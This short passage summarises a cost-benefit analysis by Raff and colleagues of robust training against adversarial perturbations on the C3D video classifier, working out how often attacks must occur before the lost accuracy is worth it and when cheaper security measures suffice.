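With 95% accuracy and 1% of predictions under attack, robust training is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

Training on U3D noise lowered C3D's accuracy by nine points from 86.2%. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the training is worthwhile only when the attacker perturbs more than 10% of all predictions, or about 38 days' worth a year for a camera that runs continuously. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about one prediction in 860, or ten hours a year. The true thresholds are higher, because U3D still succeeded against the retrained model more than 40% of the time and the calculation leaves out the cost of training.

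Raff and colleagues therefore recommend that most companies start with cheaper measures, such as limiting access and checking predictions. They make exceptions for governments, for banks and other valuable targets, and for suppliers whose models many other companies use. They also expect the risk to grow as ordinary security improves, because adversarial attacks could then become the easiest option left.
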